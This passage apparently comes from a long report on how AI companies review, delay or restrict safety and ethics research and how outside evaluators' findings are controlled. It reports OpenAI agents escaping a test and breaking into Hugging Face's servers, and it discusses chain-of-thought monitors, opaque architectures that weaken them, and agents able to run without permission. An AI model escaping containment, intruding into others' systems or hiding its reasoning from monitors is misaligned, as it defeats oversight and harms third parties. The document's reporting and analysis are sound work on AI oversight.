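Mitchell had told Reuters that it would be a serious problem of censorship if Google blocked appropriate research for reasons unrelated to its quality. Google dismissed her in February 2021, saying she had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. She had reportedly been searching her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about inequality at the company and about Gebru's dismissal.

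Both women kept working on AI ethics. Gebru founded an independent research institute, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google may still have produced less ethics research because it had lost both leaders of its ethics team. If it later published fewer papers on the subject, these departures could explain the drop even if no remaining employee avoided the subject.

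At a staff meeting that February, Google executives promised reforms. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and guide researchers through review. She expected it to be in general use by the end of June and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing." He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that Google had to become comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

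Clearer rules would do little to help researchers who wanted to study a subject still on the list. ARY News does not report any promise to let authors decide the final wording.

### DeepMind's embargo

DeepMind has been part of Google since 2014 and merged with another Google AI group in 2023. It built its reputation partly on publishing important papers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that DeepMind had made publication harder. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the start of the report. According to the report, DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

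Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use and results that made its Gemini model look worse than others. An embargo on innovations makes commercial sense. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and rivals such as OpenAI built successful products on it. One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The commercial case is weaker for unflattering results about Gemini, which might affect customers' choices but wouldn't show a competitor how to build a better model.

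The *Financial Times* also described papers that DeepMind had stopped. According to one employee, these included research showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, and a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. DeepMind seems to have blocked the ChatGPT paper out of concern that OpenAI would see it as retaliation. A person close to DeepMind replied that it did not block papers about security vulnerabilities, and that it regularly published them once the affected company had had a chance to fix the flaw. No draft of either paper is public, so this evidence is weaker than that on the papers altered in 2020.

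Some staff said the restrictions damaged their careers, since researchers build a reputation largely through publications. The newspaper's sources also said the new rules had contributed to some departures. More than a year later, researchers at the data firm Zeki suggested a similar link, telling Fortune (2026) that DeepMind had become less successful at attracting and keeping talent over the period in which it tightened its rules. Of the people who had left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures don't show why people left. Anthropic also reviews what its staff publish, and OpenAI's employees have complained about limits there, so many of those who moved were probably not escaping review.

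### The responsibility team's move in 2026

In August 2026 Google was preparing to move about 90 people who assess AI's risks and effects on society out of DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that this "AI responsibility" team would move in early September to the global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models.

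The team's work includes testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The *Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the move, had seen an internal email and discussions on a company message board.

In 2020, Google's researchers had to consult policy staff about sensitive projects. Under a new reporting line, the people running these risk studies would belong to the same organisation as the company's lobbyists. That gives their managers a stronger interest in how results affect policy debates, and staff may start to anticipate objections. Reports so far describe the change and employees' worries about it, but don't identify any test the team has dropped or any finding that has been changed.

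### What company laboratories publish

If review discourages certain research, fewer papers on those subjects should appear. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful counts of such papers. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, a public database of research, and the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

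The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "risk", then had a language model check the results. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. A language model assigned each paper to one of eight categories. The researchers divided credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper.

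On this adjusted basis, about a sixth of the companies' 1,527 papers were on safety and reliability, compared with about an eighth of the universities' 3,578. The companies' safety research focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues write that only academic researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias. That is probably too strong, because they also cite DeepMind research on the social and ethical risks of language models.

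They also searched all the generative AI papers for particular risks and settings. The first two columns of figures below are their adjusted counts for the six largest groups, and the last two convert these to rates.

| Subject of the search | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
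| Medical settings | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Companies wrote about misinformation and medicine at less than half the universities' rate. But they wrote about hallucinations (false statements by a language model) and similar errors about twice as often as universities did, even though these are among the most obvious faults in their products. This is hard to explain if company reviewers simply block research on product weaknesses. Companies have a strong commercial reason to study errors because customers will pay for a more accurate model. Companies and universities differed little on persuasion and flattery, and both published very few papers on these topics.

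An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), also found that company safety research was concentrated in a few areas. It identified 80 papers on how to develop AI safely that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving the human feedback used in training and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability. Only nine were about testing for dangerous capabilities, and none was about risks from several AI systems interacting.

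Delaney and colleagues also considered which research the companies had a reason to do, published or not. Training on human feedback, for example, started as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful. They noted that companies may also have good reason to withhold some research on resisting attacks, because it could show attackers how to defeat the safeguards.

### Why the counts can't isolate review

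These studies don't cover the right period to test the 2020 policy. Strauss and colleagues' data begin in January 2020, only five months before the sensitive-topics review, so there is almost no earlier data to compare with the years that followed. Delaney and colleagues' data begin in 2022. Their definition of safety research also leaves out bias, so they couldn't have detected a retreat from the subjects Google called sensitive.

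Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023. They mention that it may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, but also that it had taken on the Gemini product and was no longer purely a research laboratory. Microsoft and three of the universities also published noticeably less, though DeepMind's fall was the largest. A real decline at universities would be surprising, since *Whose Safety?* shows that ten leading conferences accepted 14,513 papers in 2024, up 35% on the year before, so part of the apparent fall may come from gaps in the database.

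An embargo can also temporarily reduce the number of papers published without suppressing any. Suppose a laboratory writes 20 papers a month and starts delaying half of them by six months. It will publish 180 papers in the first year instead of 240, a drop of 25%, and 240 again the next year.

Industry's share of AI research was already shrinking before reporters learned of DeepMind's embargo. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the percentage of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020. Either share could fall because universities published more, and neither figure separates Google from companies with different publication rules. Since 2018,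 industry papers at the five conferences have also documented their code and data better than academic papers, possibly because companies now publish mainly when they would no longer lose a competitive advantage by releasing these materials.

Safety research was growing across the field. According to *Whose Safety?*, it rose from 0.5% of papers at the ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. A company whose researchers moved from bias to alignment was therefore following a general trend. Strauss and colleagues attribute the change at companies to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that prioritizes unlikely but catastrophic risks, both of which could influence research without any paper review.

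Review can also distort the counts, as edited summaries distorted NIH's spending figures. The draft on recommendation systems contained a warning about "disinformation", a word Strauss and colleagues searched for, but the published paper referred to "accurate information" instead. If an abstract were changed this way, their search would miss the paper. A count by employer would also miss the recommendation paper, because it didn't credit its Google authors.

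A better test would track Google's listed and unlisted topics, starting several years before June 2020, and compare them with the same topics at companies that had no such policy. It would also need to track individual researchers to separate those who changed subject from those who left. Google's records of its early consultations would be even more useful because they would show which projects researchers proposed but never started.

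## OpenAI: economic research and the dismissal of safety researchers

Reuters could show how Google's reviewers had changed papers because it obtained internal documents. Most of the evidence about OpenAI comes from people who resigned or were dismissed. A senior policy researcher left in 2024, partly because he found it hard to publish, and limits on publishing reportedly contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team in 2025. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. They deny this and say that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. Such reports are evidence of a chilling effect, but they don't show what research, if any, OpenAI's staff have given up.

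### Brundage's resignation

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving the company after more than six years. His team worked on how OpenAI and the rest of society should prepare for AGI. According to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), he wrote in a farewell essay that OpenAI had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes a passage in which he blamed the company's prominence, writing that people now reviewed its publications from so many angles that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me".

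Brundage also left because he thought warnings about AI would carry more weight from a nonprofit, since people often dismiss them as hype when they come from industry. Meyer suggests that a reorganisation may also have contributed, though Brundage did not give it as a reason. Other executives had already taken over some of his policy research, and OpenAI was now splitting up his team and moving its economists under Aaron Chatterji, the company's first chief economist.

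His statement is fairly strong evidence, because he signed it and seems to have held no grudge against the company. He listed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the people who had commented on drafts, and he still encouraged others to work there if they took their influence on its culture seriously. But in the passages that Meyer and Gizmodo quote, he complains about the amount of review and doesn't mention any paper that OpenAI blocked, though repeated comments can make a paper not worth finishing even if nobody rejects it.

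After leaving OpenAI, Brundage planned to continue working on the same subjects independently, including the regulation of advanced AI, forecasts of its progress and its economic effects.

Employees had only recently become freer to complain. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman said that in May 2024 OpenAI had removed clauses requiring employees to stay silent and allowing the company to revoke stock options it had already granted. The lack of similar complaints from earlier years is therefore weak evidence that employees had none.

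### Cunningham and the economics team

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Four unnamed sources told WIRED that the change had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the opening of WIRED's report.

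One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 after concluding it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. The sources said his parting message to colleagues described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Cunningham declined to comment.

The reply from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, is better documented because WIRED obtained a copy. "My POV on hard subjects is not that we shouldn't talk about them," he told staff. He argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution because it was putting AI into the world, and that people therefore expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes and to "build the solutions" as well as raise problems.

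Kwon's memo could give a manager a reason to hold back an estimate of job losses until OpenAI had a remedy to announce with it, although the memo did not forbid any subject. A remedy for mass unemployment is much harder to produce than an estimate. It is unclear whether any manager applied the memo this way.

OpenAI denied it had narrowed the research. Its spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the team's scope had grown since Chatterji's arrival, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). He said the team's analysis covered possible disruptions as well as benefits.

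OpenAI had an incentive to be cautious. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of its rival Anthropic, had repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. If OpenAI had forecast job losses, it might have drawn the same attack. Chatterji also reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert on damage control. This reporting line is a conflict of interest, like the one in Google's plan for its AI responsibility team, but it doesn't prove that anyone interfered with a paper.

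### What the economists published

If the four sources are right, the team should have published a smaller share of its work on economic harm after Chatterji took over in October 2024. The counts of company papers by Strauss and colleagues and by Delaney and colleagues can't show whether this happened, because they don't separate OpenAI's economists from its other researchers, and both end before Cunningham left.

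As an example of what the team released under Chatterji, Gizmodo and eWeek both cite a finding that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. This fits the claim that OpenAI preferred good news, but economists with complete freedom might have published it too. The finding also has implications for jobs, because fifty minutes is about a tenth of an eight-hour day, and an employer could use the saved time to produce more or to do the same work with roughly a tenth fewer hours. An economist could therefore publish the figure needed to estimate job losses without publishing the estimate.

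OpenAI's denial and the sources' complaint could both be true. Suppose, for illustration, that a team publishes six papers a year, three of them on economic harm, and then grows and publishes 15 a year, still with three on harm. The team has expanded its scope without cutting its output on harm, but the share of its papers on harm has fallen from 50% to 20%. An economist who wanted to write a fourth paper on harm and met resistance could fairly complain.

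Even a full list of publications would be hard to interpret, because the team's manager and remit changed around the time the alleged limits on its publishing began. A dated draft that someone had stopped or altered, like the Google papers Reuters examined, would be more useful. The eWeek and Gizmodo summaries of the WIRED report mention no such draft. The claim that OpenAI withheld research therefore relies on four anonymous but apparently well-placed people, and the evidence for topic avoidance is even weaker. Cunningham moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

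### Why readable reasoning is both a trade secret and a safety question

The second dispute at OpenAI concerned the designs, or architectures, of its AI models. In late 2024 the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A person or another AI model can read this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, and may notice that the reasoning model is planning something it shouldn't.

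In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers used the agents' written reasoning to investigate, which was possible only because the agents had put enough of it into words. A model with a different design could do more of the intermediate work in its internal calculations, which people can't read directly. It might reason for longer and solve harder problems, but a monitor would have less to check.

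A company that finds such a design has a commercial reason to hide it, since competitors could copy it. Outside safety researchers have an equally good reason to ask about it, because a monitor that catches most misbehaviour in one model may miss it in the next if the new model writes down less of its reasoning. Outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust the monitor unless they know what changed.

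Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to agree on limits. A company may be willing to give up a powerful but opaque design only if its rivals do the same. The companies have to describe the designs in some detail to agree on what to ban, and they need some view of one another's models to check compliance. Both steps could expose trade secrets.

Publicity can also do harm. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", but also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. The three researchers OpenAI later dismissed wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

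OpenAI also had reason to worry about theft. According to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), five people told Reuters that employees had warned executives and the board that access to internal documents was too broad. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems.

Anthropic is also cautious about architectures. In October it gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems but excluded model architectures because of the high risk of a leak.

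Companies can partly avoid this conflict by publishing how well their monitors work without publishing how they are designed. OpenAI has released tests that measure how easily a monitor can detect problems from a model's reasoning. Outsiders could tell from a falling score that there was a problem, but without knowing the cause, they could not judge whether the next model was likely to be worse. One of the dismissed researchers had been looking for the cause of such a fall in Astra-class models.

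### The leak investigation and the dismissals

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining, all three had contributed, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to a 2025 paper that urged companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable. The fullest account of their dismissal is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

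In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

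Meanwhile OpenAI had let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the main technical contact, and Greenblatt helped METR analyse the records. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would not see enough. He communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal chat system and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

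Within weeks of the article about Astra, OpenAI began looking for who had leaked the information. In September its security staff questioned several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

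The news broke on 1 October. Common Dreams relayed the first *Wall Street Journal* report, in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had accused the researchers of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI was less specific in its official statement, saying the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

### The two accounts

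| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | None of them shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company |
| Contact with outsiders | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group | Such contact was part of Korbak's and Balesni's jobs, and OpenAI was still developing its rules during the Hugging Face inquiry |
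| Signal | OpenAI had not approved the app, but its use was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security precaution |
| Motive | OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns | The stated reasons were a pretext for punishing people who spoke up about safety or worked with outsiders |

Wang's case was a separate matter. She said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email inbox. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to do so. In September she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she says she reported to the executive within minutes and did not share.

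OpenAI's public explanation of this point is unclear. In a statement in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the company accused the three of breaking policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. But a spokeswoman later told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself. It may have objected to something she did with the information, but it has not said what.

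On 8 October, Korbak, Balesni and Wang posted their letter, addressed to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They denied leaking the information about Astra. The company's research leaders replied publicly the next day, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints their reply in full. OpenAI claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but gave no details, because it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Greenblatt also denied giving confidential information to The Information. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

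Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after an investigation and cited Signal as at least part of the grounds. The researchers say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled, and OpenAI has published no evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a rule.

Proof of a violation would not settle the motive either, since an employer can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. It would help to know whether other employees had used Signal to talk to outside researchers, and whether OpenAI had dismissed them too.

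### Reported fear among staff

Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid of raising safety concerns. If conduct that was normal one month can get people fired the next, the three wrote in their letter, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Employees who are unsure what is allowed and could be fired for a mistake may avoid even permitted contact with outsiders.

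Wang said that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". In 2024 the company reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its superalignment team, for alleged leaks. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Another unexplained case could make employees more uncertain even if OpenAI was justified in both cases.

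The reports of fear are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with the company. OpenAI replied that employees debate safety every day and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff like Kempner's survey of NIH-funded researchers, which asked what people had changed in their work as well as how they felt.

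What people are afraid of also matters. Korbak was describing fear of conversations, and a researcher with that fear could stop talking to outsiders but keep working on readable reasoning inside OpenAI. The work would then lose criticism from people with no stake in the company, and rivals would find it harder to reach agreement, but a count of papers by subject would not show either effect.

If OpenAI staff wrote fewer papers with outside safety groups from 2027 while similar collaborations at other companies continued, that would support Korbak's claim. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has already published several joint studies with OpenAI. Staff petitions offer another rough comparison. The three researchers say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 call to slow the development of advanced AI. If far fewer signed a similar petition later, fear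 could be the reason, though some employees might have changed their minds.

### Congress and the new rules on outside contact

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. The deadline for answers was 13 November, but it is unclear whether OpenAI replied.

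The lawmakers wanted employees to speak freely because, they wrote, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar in August without mentioning those warnings.

California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general criticised an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

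The dismissed researchers had asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. On 16 November it announced agreements with four such organisations, and some of the terms set rules of this kind for people involved in the assessments. Staff at Apollo, one of the four, may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI first if anyone else contacts them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce, another of the four, is also limited to researchers OpenAI has approved.

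Apollo is also limited in what it can publish from these conversations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that let Apollo report what an employee has told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

These rules should make approved employees more confident about what they may say. They are much less help to an employee outside the approved group who notices a problem and wants to discuss it quietly with an assessor. That employee would have to tell OpenAI about the contact before saying anything of substance, and the people most worried about losing their jobs are the least likely to do so.

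## Outside evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities

Apollo and the other assessors that OpenAI chose in November 2026 need OpenAI's permission to study its unreleased models. One of them, METR, has described its terms with AI companies in detail and admits that it shaped one report partly to protect its relationships with them. In autumn 2026 some evaluators gained more control over their conclusions, but the companies still controlled much of the supporting evidence, and OpenAI also controlled the questions.

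### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 report

In its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not audited either model. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, and there was no formal expectation that its results would influence a release.

By August 2025, METR could publish its own report on GPT-5, but it still worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR disclosed this arrangement in a note on its independence.

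Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions. They covered details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He repeated METR's statement that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. The checklist matters most for verifying that statement, because METR could not test everything itself and relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about the model, and readers can't see the exact wording of those assurances.

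If an evaluator doesn't publish its own report, its results may reach the public only through the company's account. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models.

OpenAI also had to approve a post that METR (2025) published in October. The post summarised METR's earlier review of OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The experiments tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to exceed OpenAI's danger thresholds. OpenAI gave METR guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and METR called that scope intentionally narrow. METR made 17 recommendations. If OpenAI had cut one from the post, its staff would still have received it, but METR might never have made a recommendation about a concern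 outside the scope.

METR has nevertheless published severe criticism of a company that gives it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic cited as evidence. Five months later Anthropic gave METR wider access, so evaluators don't always lose access when they criticize a company harshly.

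### How METR negotiated the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) appeared in May under better terms. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly do so on a small scale, but could not make such an operation highly resistant to being shut down. The process had these steps:

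1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and could redact them or make them anonymous. Until it approved any, it could withdraw from the project without METR telling the public.
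4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits and additions in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the text.

The option to withdraw silently could have made the industry look more careful than it was. If five companies joined a study like this and the one with the weakest safeguards left before approving any facts, readers would see a study of four fairly careful companies and not know that a fifth had taken part. Nothing indicates that this happened in METR's pilot, but the terms would have hidden it.

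METR also described its own compromises. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons of companies' capabilities or safety. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to readers. METR said it did these things partly because its work relies on strong relationships with the companies. It stands by its claims and conclusions.

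A careful author with no relationship to protect might also cut a weak and marginal claim. Avoiding comparisons between companies is a greater loss, because a government deciding which company to inspect first would want to know whose monitoring was weakest. METR had already gathered much of the relevant information, so avoiding the comparisons was closer to withholding than to topic avoidance. It would become topic avoidance if METR designed later studies so that nobody could compare the companies.

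OpenAI did not immediately make the better terms its general practice. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had again required review and approval of METR's text, this time for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research published their inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded any assessment of how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

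OpenAI also defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from that week. In a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, the company said some of the relevant activity had begun in May and that the compromise of its own systems had continued after 13 July. The inquiry did not cover either period.

The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, according to Reuters. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also edited the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

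Mother Jones doubted that this was a complete study, noting that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers had acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The researchers stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment and praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided. Greenblatt considers the release of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, an excellent precedent. But he and his colleagues acknowledged that their worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

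More time and better analysis would have made the account of that week more reliable, but would not have shown whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because the agreement excluded that subject.

### The dispute over editorial control

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to let embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period, publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI said they should have editorial independence.

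Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter that month. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. At the end of September, leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

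Two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed by 8 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

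Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

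Anthropic's answer therefore confirms part of the claim. OpenAI's denial may accurately describe its position in October, but four months earlier it had required approval of METR's full text.

The companies' concern about leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator may learn secrets from several competitors. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation (METR, 2026). This reduces the risk of a leak, but it also means some METR staff can't see everything that might help them judge a colleague's conclusion.

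Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also found an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest. METR, which relies on donations, reported raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but donors cannot give it access to unreleased models.

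### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures.

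Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question them but not reveal the redacted content. METR had proposed that companies also allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Much of that subject may need to stay confidential, but dangerous details could be redacted without requiring SecureBio to get approval for its conclusions.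 Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

### METR's redacted evidence on faster AI development

Anthropic removed a lot from METR's November report on the company but left the evaluator's conclusion intact. METR had studied internal data from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase.

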